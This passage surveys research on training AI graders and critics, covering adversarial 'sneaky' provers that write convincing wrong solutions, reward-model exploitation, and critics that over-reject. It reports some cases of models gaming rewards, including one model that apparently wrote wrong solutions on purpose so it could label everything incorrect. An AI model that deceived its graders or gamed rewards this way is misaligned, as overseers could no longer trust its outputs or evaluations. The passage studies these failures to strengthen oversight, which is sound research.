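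*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found this problem in real classifiers. In one example, a premise describes a woman beside two children who are eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in the hypothesis makes it false. A classifier trained only on verb edits may learn to look at verbs and ignore numbers.

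Researchers trained classifiers on 700 sentence pairs and an edited version of each pair, with only one type of edit per classifier. The classifier trained on edits that inserted words correctly labelled 79% of new examples of that type, compared with 75% for a classifier trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. But on edits that added or removed a negation, it scored 55%, while the classifier trained on ordinary examples scored 69%. Including more types of edit without enlarging the training set improved accuracy on sentences from a different collection.

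Joshi and He also analysed a simple linear model in which several features indicate the right label but the edits change only some of them. The unedited features are the same in the original and edited versions, so they look irrelevant to the label. Under the paper's assumptions, training on the edits is worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, measured by the squared distance between the two classes.

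Small edits may also be no better than other ways of adding data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples helped on unfamiliar texts, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) reports that looser rewrites gave better results than people's minimal edits in some tests of sentiment classifiers. The rewrites had more varied language, which may matter more than keeping each pair as close as possible.

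Even careful edits can introduce new shortcuts. The neural network that Kaushik and colleagues trained only on edited reviews correctly classified 89.1% of new edited reviews but only 62.5% of originals. It had apparently learned patterns that were common in the workers' edits but less useful in ordinary reviews. In the sentence-pair task, Joshi and He found that the workers' edits made two known shortcuts worse: relying on negation words and relying on how many words the two sentences shared.

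### Wrong labels and unstable training

The closer two answers are in quality, the more likely people are to disagree about which is better. Suppose the true difference is d, on the same scale as the grader's scores, and raters choose the worse answer with probability σ(−d), as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They would mislabel 1.8% of pairs with a difference of 4 and 47.5% of pairs with a difference of 0.1. These are the same numbers as the pushes in the earlier table. So once a grader's margins match the true differences, the pairs that push it hardest also have the least reliable labels.

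This danger is greater for matters of judgement, including pairs of two strong answers, than for errors with a definite check. The answers 15 and 14.40 look alike, but anyone can confirm which is right. For Plan-RewardBench, three language models scored each record from 1 to 5, and the median scores in a close pair differed by one point. The models' scores for a single record could also differ by one point without automatically triggering further review, so some close pairs may have reflected ordinary disagreement. The researchers therefore had another model compare the two records directly and dropped pairs where it disagreed with the original ranking. This removes doubtful labels, but it can also remove correctly labelled pairs that were too hard for the checking model.

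Wrong labels do the most damage when the grader is otherwise accurate. Suppose a grader scores the better answer 4 points higher in each of 1,000 pairs, but 20 of the pairs have the wrong answer marked as better. The margin on those 20 is −4, so each pushes with a strength of 0.982. Their combined push is 19.6, compared with 17.6 for the other 980. A developer who selected the pairs with the lowest margins, hoping to find hard negatives, would collect all 20 mislabelled pairs first.

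Repeatedly selecting hard examples can cause problems even when the labels have no obvious faults. When Lightman and colleagues retrained the grader that selected examples as new labels came in, the process became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting graders were no better than those trained after a single round of selection. Starting with easy pairs and gradually introducing closer ones might help. Plan-RewardBench could support this approach because its pairs vary in difficulty, although its researchers did not train a grader this way.

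## What changes when a second model writes the errors?

A hard negative stops being hard once the grader has learned to reject it. One way to keep producing hard negatives is to train a second model, the generator, to write errors that the current grader accepts. The generator earns a reward when the grader passes its flawed work, and the grader earns a reward for correct verdicts. As the grader learns to reject the old errors, the generator has to find subtler ones to keep earning rewards.

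In the ticket problem, the generator might begin with "0.8p = 12, so p = 16". Once the grader has learned to redo the division, the generator could switch to "20% of 12 is 2.40, so the full price is 14.40", where the arithmetic is right. If the grader then learns to check which price the percentage refers to, the generator needs another kind of mistake.

### From counterfeiters to sneaky provers

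The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), in which a generator produces imitations of real data and a discriminator tries to tell the two apart. In the ideal case, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the imitations end up with the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator can do no better than guess. That is fine if the aim is to train the generator, but training a grader requires the generator to keep producing errors, and some way to check that they are errors.

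*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used known answers for this check. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained one language model, the prover, to play two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. The helpful role was to write correct solutions that a much smaller grader would accept, and the sneaky role was to write incorrect solutions that the grader would accept. In each round, the researchers trained a new grader on solutions from the original prover and all earlier rounds, half of them correct, and then trained the prover against that grader.

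The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. One gave 45 + 90 as 110 and 3 × 60 as 150. A solution from a later round calculated how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps followed from that.

The graders also became harder to fool. New sneaky provers trained to attack them generally took longer to succeed against graders from later rounds. People also became less likely to judge sneaky solutions correctly as the rounds went on, but this result came from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The researchers suggested using sneaky provers to plant errors for training critics.

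The game made the prover less accurate than one trained only to get answers right. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this by leaving the problem-solving to a separate model. A translator rewrites that model's solution so that a small grader can check it, while a sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer. With the translator, accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the grader in the second round than in the first.

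### Altering one step at a time

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to single steps. Their "sneaky generator" takes a correct step from a solution, chooses one of five kinds of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to contain that error. A critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, then writes a short critique and a verdict. Both models began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

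Another model, the solver, tests whether the altered step is wrong by repeatedly finishing the solution from both the original step and the altered one. The change counts as an error only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. The generator wins if its change passes this test and the critic misses the error. When the researchers stopped penalising the generator for changes that failed the test, the share that passed fell to 12.1%, from 21.5% before the game began.

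They tested the critic on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, and the scores are balanced accuracies:

| Benchmark | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K (human step labels) | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

On DeltaBench, the critic's detection rate fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, but its balanced accuracy rose because it accepted 68.2% of correct steps, up from 45.9%. On PRM800K, its detection rate rose by only 2.7 points, while its acceptance of correct steps rose by 7.0. The critic also practised on correct steps during the game, which may be why much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

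It is also unclear how much the generator's own learning contributed. The errors in round 1 came from a generator that had learned only by imitating examples, yet that round accounts for 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench. The second round contributed more on PRM800K, but it also roughly doubled the training data.

The critic helped guide other models. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote each step that the critic rejected, up to five times, its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 78.0% to 83.0%.

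### A generator that adapts to the grader

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a similar game, called APRM, to train a grader that classifies steps without writing critiques. The rewards are:

| Generator's step | Grader's verdict | Generator's reward | Grader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

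The generator therefore does better with an obvious error than with no error, and best with an error that the grader misses. Half of the grader's training steps come from reference solutions, and the other half are errors from the current generator and its past versions. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B.

The paper follows the generator's errors on one problem about a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After an odd roll, every odd number on the die doubles, and after an even roll, every even number halves. The problem asks for the chance of rolling a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found that the chance is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it weighted the two cases equally and got 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

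To test the grader, the researchers used it to guide models solving problems from five mathematics benchmarks. They compared it with a grader trained on fixed hard negatives and with ReST-MCTS, which trains a grader on steps from a search through possible solutions. Some of the averages printed in the paper do not match its individual scores, so the table gives both:

| Grader | GPT-OSS-120B, recomputed | Printed | Gemma-3-27B, recomputed | Printed |
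|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRM | 83.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| Hard negatives | 80.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ReST-MCTS | 80.7% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 72.6% |

APRM leads the hard negatives by 3.3 points with one solver and 5.6 with the other. With GPT-OSS-120B, most of the lead comes from one benchmark, OlympiadBench, where APRM scores 89.4% and the hard negatives score 79.2%. Across the four solvers tested, APRM's recomputed lead over ReST-MCTS is 2.3 points, not the 3.4 the paper reports.

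The recomputed averages also undercut one of the paper's arguments. The printed average of 72.6% puts ReST-MCTS 7.6 points below a method that uses only prompting, and the researchers use this gap to support their view that graders trained on fixed data cope badly with stronger solvers. With the recomputed average, ReST-MCTS is about 2 points above that method.

APRM also did well as a training reward. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on the 500-problem set after training with APRM's scores, compared with 83.0% using ReST-MCTS and 80.0% using only a reward for correct final answers.

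### Answers that a reward model overrates

A generator can also look for whole answers that a reward model scores too highly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a generator to write answers that the target reward model rates well and a second reward model rates badly. The researchers pair each of these with an ordinary answer, mark the ordinary one as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the generator could no longer find answers that the new reward model scored too highly.

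The main benefit was that a policy trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional reward model before it began to exploit the scores. The policy's best performance rose only slightly in a test with simulated preferences, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Ordinary benchmarks may miss this kind of improvement because they contain few of the strange answers that a policy produces when it is trained to get high scores. The process took about three times as much computation as conventional training.

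Adv-RM may be less suited to reasoning steps. In the APRM experiments, a grader trained with an adapted version averaged 76.1% with GPT-OSS-120B and 59.9% with Gemma-3-27B, scoring lower both times than the grader trained on hard negatives. But the adaptation used different data and a different task from the original, so this is weak evidence against the method.

### Who decides that a step is wrong?

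These games need a label for every error, and the generator can exploit any flaw in the labelling. APRM assigns labels with a program that compares the generator's step with the reference step. The new step must be similar in wording and length but not identical. The program then compares features such as names, numbers and the order of operations and, when it can extract formulas, checks whether they are equivalent.

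A valid alternative could fail this comparison. Suppose the reference step is 0.8p = 12 and the generator writes 8p = 120. If the program moves all the terms in each equation to one side and subtracts the first equation from the second, it gets 7.2p − 108. This is zero only when p = 15, so the program could treat the new step as wrong.

The grader would then lose a point for correctly accepting the mislabelled step, 8p = 120, and the generator would gain one. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 supposed errors are really valid steps, and that the grader accepts all 50. If it detects 90% of the 950 real errors, it misses 95, so about a third of the generator's 145 successes are mislabelled steps. If it detects 99%, it misses only 9 or 10, and about 84% of the successes are mislabelled steps. As the grader improved, a larger share of its penalties would therefore be for correct judgements, even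 before the generator learned to produce more mislabelled steps.

Chen and colleagues' test does not depend on the wording of a reference step, but it measures whether a step leads the solver to a wrong answer rather than whether the step is false. It can therefore count a true step as wrong, as can other labels that come from finishing a solution many times. This can also happen by chance, since a solver that succeeds half the time from a valid step will still fail four times in a row in about 6% of cases. The test also discards real errors that the solver sometimes corrects, although a grader should catch them.

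Final answers are an even cruder guide to individual steps. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to solve problems alongside a discriminator that scores short sections of its reasoning. Part of the discriminator's reward depends on whether its scores agree with the correctness of the final answer, so approving a sound section counts against it when the final answer is wrong. The researchers also warn that the discriminator may drift towards approving everything.

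Adv-RM relies on a second reward model to identify overrated answers, so it misses those that both models overrate. Human annotators agreed that the overrated answer was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model under attack. Disagreement between reward models reliably indicated low quality only when it was extreme. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 for the generator's answers, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers.

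*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) replaces its AI reviewers of research papers as better reviewers appear. It rewards new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, which corrected a bias towards AI writing. But the same reward could teach a reviewer to reject a good paper because a model wrote it.

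People also make labelling mistakes. The APRM paper describes a solution that wrongly applied a test for alternating series to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The grader missed the error, and the paper incorrectly states in its comment on the example that the series converges. It diverges because the signs change in blocks, and the block with ⌊√n⌋ = k has 2k + 1 terms, each close to 1/k, so it adds or subtracts about 2 however large k becomes.

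### When the game stops teaching

A grader can improve faster than the model that writes its errors. After one round of SPC, the new generator beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time. Adding data from that contest to the first round's data reduced the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. When the researchers instead used data from matching the new generator with the original critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time, the score rose to 77.7%. *TraceForge* (2026), which trains a generator to imitate genuine reasoning, limits the critic's early lead by stopping initial training once the critic gives the genuine example a probability at least 0.2 higher than the imitation.

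A grader can also score well by recognising the source of a solution. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, most solutions from the helpful prover were correct and most from the sneaky prover were not, so a difference in style could reveal the label. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance. Under another reward, which put the correctness required by each role ahead of convincing the grader, the roles stayed easy to separate and the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to succeed. Visible edits in planted errors create the same problem, but here the generator can also develop new signs of authorship as it trains.

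Researchers disagree about how large the grader should be. *TraceForge* reports that a critic smaller than its generator learned shortcuts and gave the generator nothing to learn from, and concludes that a smaller model cannot judge a larger one. Kirchner and colleagues succeeded with graders that used a thousandth of the prover's computation, while a grader as large as the prover did not become more robust. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a grader like itself. Liu and colleagues also improved a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator. The labels may explain the difference, since the *TraceForge* critic learns to distinguish genuine reasoning from imitations, while the other two systems use known answers.

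### Forgetting and collapse

A generator may settle on a few kinds of error that fool the grader, a problem called mode collapse. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes generators that produce one kind of output at a time and switch whenever the discriminator learns to reject it. A grader trained only on the latest errors could forget the earlier ones. It might learn to catch wrong percentages but stop catching arithmetic errors, and the generator could then go back to writing p = 16.

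The usual remedy is to keep old errors in the training set, as APRM does. Kim and Lee give each round twice the weight of the one before, so after three rounds the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The APRM experiments do not include a grader trained without the older errors, so they do not show how much keeping those errors helps.

To keep errors varied, APRM also penalises a generator for moving away from its starting point and rewards it for spreading probability over many outputs. The paper proves that with a penalty of this kind, the best strategy gives every possible output some probability. But that probability can be tiny. With two terms of weight w each, the ideal probability of output a is proportional to

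√π₀(a) × e^(V(a) / 2w)

where π₀(a) is its initial probability and V(a) is its expected reward. For a wrong step, V(a) is the chance that the grader accepts it. The paper sets both weights to 0.01. If two errors start out equally likely, and the grader accepts one 30% of the time and the other 20%, the ideal generator writes the first e⁵, or about 148, times as often. This is close to collapse, although training may stop well before it reaches the ideal.

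In practice, the generated errors seem to cover a narrow range. The APRM grader repeatedly missed solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions, and the researchers suspect that their generator seldom produced such errors. With Adv-RM, adding more than about 1,000 overrated answers made later policies worse, probably because the answers were too alike. SPC partly guards against this with a list of five error types, but it may miss errors that fit none of them.

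### What the convergence theorem assumes

The APRM paper also offers a proof that training converges to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. According to the proof, the added penalties give each player a single best strategy against any fixed opponent, with its payoff curving downwards on either side. The paper infers from this that the whole game is "strongly monotone", a condition under which suitable training methods steadily approach the equilibrium.

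The inference does not hold for games in general. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y and receive

−x²/2 + 2xy and −y²/2 + 2xy

Each payoff has a single peak when the other player's number is fixed. The best reply to y is x = 2y, and the best reply to x is y = 2x. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, but if both players start at 1 and keep giving their best replies, they move to 2, then 4, then 8. To prevent this, the penalties have to outweigh the players' effects on each other. The paper does not show that they do, and its penalty weights are 0.01 while its rewards are as large as 1.

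A second gap is that the theorem treats each player as choosing probabilities directly, whereas training adjusts a neural network's parameters. A small change in these parameters can alter many probabilities at once. The researchers acknowledge that training may never find an equilibrium even if one exists, and they do not claim to have found one.

APRM's two stabilising methods still seem to matter. One is the reward for varied outputs, and the other is an update rule that uses the previous step's gradient to reduce circling. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, APRM averaged 84.7% on three benchmarks with both methods, 80.4% without the reward for variety, 78.7% without the update rule and 77.9% without either. ReST-MCTS, which involves no adversarial game, averaged 81.3% on the same benchmarks.

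## Must a critic also learn to dismiss false objections?

A critic that trains mostly on flawed work may learn to expect an error in every solution. Asked to check "0.8p = 12, so p = 15", it might reply: "The discount was 20%, so adding 20% of 12 restores the full price. The answer should be 14.40." This objection makes the same mistake as the near miss in the ticket problem. It sounds specific and plausible, but anyone who accepts it will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

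### How training on flaws can cause over-criticism

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, worked out when a reward for correct verdicts pushes a critic towards rejection. Let r be the share of training answers that are correct, A the critic's chance of accepting a correct answer, and D its chance of rejecting a flawed one. Its average accuracy in training is

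rA + (1 − r)D

Over a short stretch of training, the critic gains on one kind of answer mainly by losing on the other, so A + D stays close to some constant k. Replacing D with k − A gives

(2r − 1)A + (1 − r)k

If fewer than half of the answers are correct, 2r − 1 is negative, and the critic scores higher in training by accepting fewer answers. For example, if r is 0.1 and the critic lowers A by 10 percentage points while raising D by 10, its training accuracy rises by 8 points. Its accuracy on an even mix of correct and flawed answers stays the same.

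In the experiments, one model both wrote and critiqued solutions. Only about 10% of its solutions were correct early in training and 45% late, so the reward favoured rejection throughout. After training on randomly chosen solutions, the critic reached 74.9% accuracy on an even mix of correct and flawed solutions. Accuracy rose to 77.4% when the researchers gave the rarer label a larger reward, and to 78.6% when they instead trained the critic on one correct and one flawed solution per question. They did not report false rejections separately for these runs, so the results fit the derivation but do not directly show that the first critic rejected solutions too often.

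A more extreme failure occurred when the researchers rewarded only the critiques but still had the model write the solutions. The model appeared to take a shortcut by writing wrong solutions on purpose and then labelling everything incorrect.

Training a critic mostly on flawed examples doesn't always harm it. When Tang and colleagues raised the share of flawed solutions from half to three-quarters in a set of 10,000 critiques, the critic's success rate barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.6%. Its F1 score for locating errors, which would fall if it rejected many more sound solutions, rose from 40.2 to 41.0. The milder imbalance may help explain this, since a quarter of the solutions were still sound, compared with 10% in Yang and colleagues' data. The training method may also matter, because the critic learned to imitate critiques that gave a corrected solution, so a bare verdict of "wrong"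 would not have matched its training data.

Strong general models reject sound work too. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested graders on 11 sound and 10 flawed proofs. GPT-5.4 rejected an average of 2.67 sound proofs over three trials, sometimes for gaps that did not exist. A related model instructed to be strict rejected 3.67 sound proofs and caught hardly any more of the flawed ones.

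Sun's own grader worked through each proof step by step. Before marking a step as flawed, it had to name a specific error and check that the error was genuine. It could also reject a proof without naming an error if it stopped making progress on steps it could not confirm. It caught all 10 flawed proofs but still rejected 3 sound ones. In two of these, both proofs of the same result, it objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal. The stated definition does allow zeros, but specialists assume there are none, so this was a poor reason to reject the proofs.

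### Flawed critiques as training examples

An objection can be right or wrong whether or not the solution is:

| Solution | Objection | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8p = 12, so p = 15 | The answer should be 12 + 2.40 = 14.40 | Not real |
| 0.8p = 12, so p = 15 | The solution does not explain where 0.8 comes from | Real but minor |
| 12 + 2.40 = 14.40 | The 20% should be of the full price | Real and substantial |
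| 12 + 2.40 = 14.40 | 20% of 12 is 2.20, not 2.40 | Not real, although the answer is wrong |

A critic that raises the last objection reaches the right verdict for a false reason. Shao and colleagues noticed that their proof grader could earn its full reward this way, because the reward depended only on its score for the proof. They had mathematicians score the critiques and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those scores. After that, a critique earned a high reward only if its score for the proof was accurate and the meta-verifier rated its reasons as sound.

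The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so the grader may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly.

False objections matter more when a critic lists many possible problems. A longer critique tends to miss fewer errors but invent more, as happened with CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training CriticGPT mostly on buggy code had made it invent bugs.

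Suppose a system rejects a solution if it confirms any objection on the list. If a sound solution attracts n false objections, and the system confirms each one independently with probability f, the chance of a false rejection is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a system accepts each false objection with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, its chance of accepting at least one is 5% for one objection, 23% for five and 40% for ten. To keep that chance below 5% with ten objections, the probability for each has to be about 0.5%. A longer list of objections can help to catch real errors, but only if the system is very good at dismissing false objections.

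### The Critic-Discernment Game

In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used false objections to train a model that solves problems. In their Critic-Discernment Game, the solver first answers a mathematics question. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The solver is told that the criticism may be misleading, and must then revise its answer or declare the criticism invalid.

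Both critics receive the same prompt, which describes the answer as wrong. The researchers did this to keep the critics' styles similar, so that the solver could not learn to recognise the misleading one by its style. The misleading critic earns a reward when the solver abandons a right answer, and the helpful critic earns one when the solver corrects a wrong answer.

Two of the paper's examples show that the solver has to learn to dismiss false objections. In one, a driver covers 907 kilometres on Monday and 582 on Tuesday, and the critic complains that the two distances might be swapped. The solver replies that the total would be the same and keeps its answer. In the other, the solver correctly calculates that the mean of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 is 31/90. The critic calls this the reciprocal of the wrong quantity. The solver agrees, works out 31/90 again several times, and ends with a garbled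 line of equations that changes the answer to 31/30.

The researchers trained the solver on 10,000 correct first answers, 10,000 cases in which it had resisted a false criticism and 10,000 in which it had corrected a real mistake. They repeated the game with the trained models. After two rounds, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 85.3% to 86.8% on grade-school problems and from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500, a harder set. The first round made almost no difference, probably because the misleading critic was still too weak.

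The researchers also trained versions with only one of the critics, and one that learned only from its own right answers. The table gives each version's F1 score for judging whether a step on MATH500 is correct, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model checks its own answers:

| Training | Error detection | Self-check, grade-school | Self-check, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
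| None | 64.4 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Right answers only | 67.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Helpful critic only | 68.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Misleading critic only | 69.7 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Both critics | 71.4 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

The version with both critics did best on all three measures. Self-checking reduced accuracy on both sets of problems when the solver was trained with only one critic. The researchers suspect that a solver trained this way learns either to rely too much on criticism or to ignore it. Some differences are small, such as 0.4 points on MATH500, which is only two problems.

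These results are indirect evidence about graders, because the game trains a solver, mainly to produce better answers. The error-detection test does resemble grading, and scores on it improved by 7 points, although training on right answers alone produced 3 of those points. The game also never deliberately pairs a false objection with a wrong answer, so a solver that knew whether its answer was right could choose the correct response without reading the criticism.

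### Separating the search for errors from the check

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a grader specifically to dismiss false objections. Their system, OSVerify, developed at Stanford, is designed to catch as many flawed solutions as possible while keeping the false rejection rate below a chosen limit, so that experts spend less time on bad work. A proposer looks for possible errors, and a validator checks them.

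The proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then divides it into two parts and divides each part again, checking each part with the full solution as context. Its instructions encourage it to report doubtful cases if a crucial step lacks support, because the validator will check them later.

The validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It first decides whether the objection is correct and applies to the solution as written. For instance, a proposed counterexample must satisfy all the conditions of the claim it is meant to refute. The validator then labels the error substantial, minor or not real. It is told to treat wrongly confirming an objection as a worse mistake than missing a real error.

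The validator judges each objection 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one objection receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold. A single convincing objection is therefore enough for rejection, even if it is false.

The design is based on the idea that checking a particular objection is easier than judging a whole solution. The researchers tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs. When the model judged whole solutions, it ranked a random flawed one as more suspect than a random sound one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors, it ranked a random substantial one above a random minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the proposed errors, so the comparison depends partly on its judgement.

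### Training the validator

The researchers collected objections to both sound and flawed solutions to competition problems. They labelled every objection to a sound solution as negative, meaning that the validator should not call it substantial. They could not label every objection to a flawed solution as positive, because some were false, such as the claim that 20% of 12 is 2.20.

For flawed solutions, the researchers therefore gave an untrained validator a correct reference solution and, where available, a marking guide. The validator checked each objection five times, and the objection became a positive example only if the validator found it substantial at least three times. The researchers discarded the rest. They also removed easy examples, which the untrained validator judged correctly all five times without the reference. This left 903 negative and 784 positive examples.

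They then trained the validator by reinforcement learning without the reference solutions. For each objection, it wrote eight assessments and earned a reward for each correct verdict. On a negative example, both "minor" and "not real" counted as correct, so the validator did not learn to tell them apart from the reward.

The table compares three graders based on gpt-oss-120b. Voting means that the model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough of the verdicts are negative. The figures are detection rates at different limits on false rejections:

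| Test set | False rejection limit | Voting | OSVerify, untrained validator | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.8% |
| Putnam100 | 5% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Putnam100 | 10% | 45.5% | 77.9% | 92.3% |
| Hard2Verify | 0% | 60.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hard2Verify | 10% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 29.5% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
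| FirstProof-Eval | 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 10% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 62.7% |

Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions to other competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research-level proofs. The validator's training data included other Putnam problems but no research-level proofs.

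At the 5% limit, checking objections separately raised detection by 32.0 points on Putnam100 and 22.1 on FirstProof-Eval, before the validator had trained on any false objections. Training then added 19.2 and 4.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the separate check.

Training mattered most on Putnam100 when no false rejections were allowed. Under that constraint, the system with the untrained validator caught 0% of the flawed solutions. This implies that the validator confirmed a false objection to at least one sound solution all 16 times, so any threshold that rejected flawed solutions would also have rejected that sound one. After training, the system could catch 85.8% of the flawed solutions without rejecting any sound ones.

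On Hard2Verify, training slightly reduced detection. The untrained validator already confirmed an error in nearly every flawed solution where the proposer had found one, and better checking could not help with errors the proposer had missed.

More computation does not explain OSVerify's advantage over voting. On Putnam100, with about 128,000 tokens per solution and a 5% limit, voting at its best settings caught 41.4% of flawed solutions, while OSVerify caught 86.2% with the untrained validator and 94.8% with the trained one.

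### How far to trust the results

The test sets are small. Putnam100 has 50 sound solutions and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5% limit allows only two false rejections in the first and one in the second. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test solutions. In a separate check, they set the threshold on 100 other sound Putnam solutions. With a 5% target, OSVerify with the untrained validator caught 77.6% of the flawed solutions and rejected 2 of the 50 sound ones, while voting could not reject anything.

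The large gain on Putnam100 after training may also reflect a shortcut. All the sound solutions in Putnam100 are official, and models wrote all the flawed ones. Most of the negative training examples also came from Putnam problems. If those examples also involved official solutions, the validator could have learned to dismiss objections to work that looks official. This shortcut would help less on FirstProof-Eval, where people and models wrote the proofs, and not at all on Hard2Verify, where models wrote everything. The gain was largest on Putnam100 and smallest on Hard2Verify, though the test sets differ in other ways.

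The researchers tested the value of checking the positive labels by training a validator without this audit. Detection at the 5% limit fell from 89.6% to 84.8% on Putnam100 and from 62.3% to 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval. On Hard2Verify the difference was only 0.6 points. Even without the audit, the trained validator did better than the untrained one on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, so rough labels were still useful.

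The negatives had no similar audit, and they are only as reliable as the labels on the sound solutions. When the researchers rechecked Hard2Verify, they found flaws in 5 of the 42 solutions that experts had marked as sound. Similar mistakes in the training set would teach the validator to dismiss real errors. Removing easy examples could make this worse, because a correct objection labelled false would look like a hard example and stay in the set.

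The researchers also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed, though the main conclusions held after corrections. The paper does not report how many false objections the experts had to read, a figure that would show how well the validator dismissed them.

### Which objections belong in the mix?

Sound solutions without objections can teach a critic when to report nothing, but they don't train a validator to judge objections. A validator needs sound solutions paired with tempting but false objections, such as the argument that adding 20% reverses a 20% discount. A developer can produce these examples by running a proposer on sound solutions and keeping the objections that the current validator tends to confirm wrongly. These are hard negatives in which the flaw is in the critique instead of the solution.

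The mix should probably also include false objections to flawed work, which Nie and colleagues discarded. In their training set, every false objection was to a sound solution and every valid one was to a flawed solution. A validator could therefore earn a perfect reward by judging the solution and ignoring the objection. This would do little harm if the only goal were to accept or reject solutions, but a critic also has to explain what is wrong. Someone who followed the false complaint about 20% of 12 would change 14.40 to 14.20 and still have the wrong answer.

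No experiment here varied only the share of false objections, so the best proportion is unknown. Nie and colleagues' nearly even split is a reasonable starting point, but a validator trained on too many false objections could learn to dismiss real ones.

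## What happens when good examples far outnumber bad ones?

Yang and colleagues' critic trained mostly on flawed answers, so it could raise its reward by rejecting more answers. By contrast, training sets for process reward models usually contain far more good steps than bad ones, an imbalance known as label skew. A grader trained on such a set can become too willing to accept flawed work.

### Where the skew comes from

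Even a collection of mostly wrong solutions can contain mostly good steps. In PRM800K, the set of about 800,000 human step labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, only 14.2% of solutions end correctly because the researchers chose convincing wrong answers. Yet 73.1% of the steps are correct. For most solutions, people labelled the steps in order and stopped at the first bad one, so a solution that first went wrong at step eight added seven good labels and one bad one.

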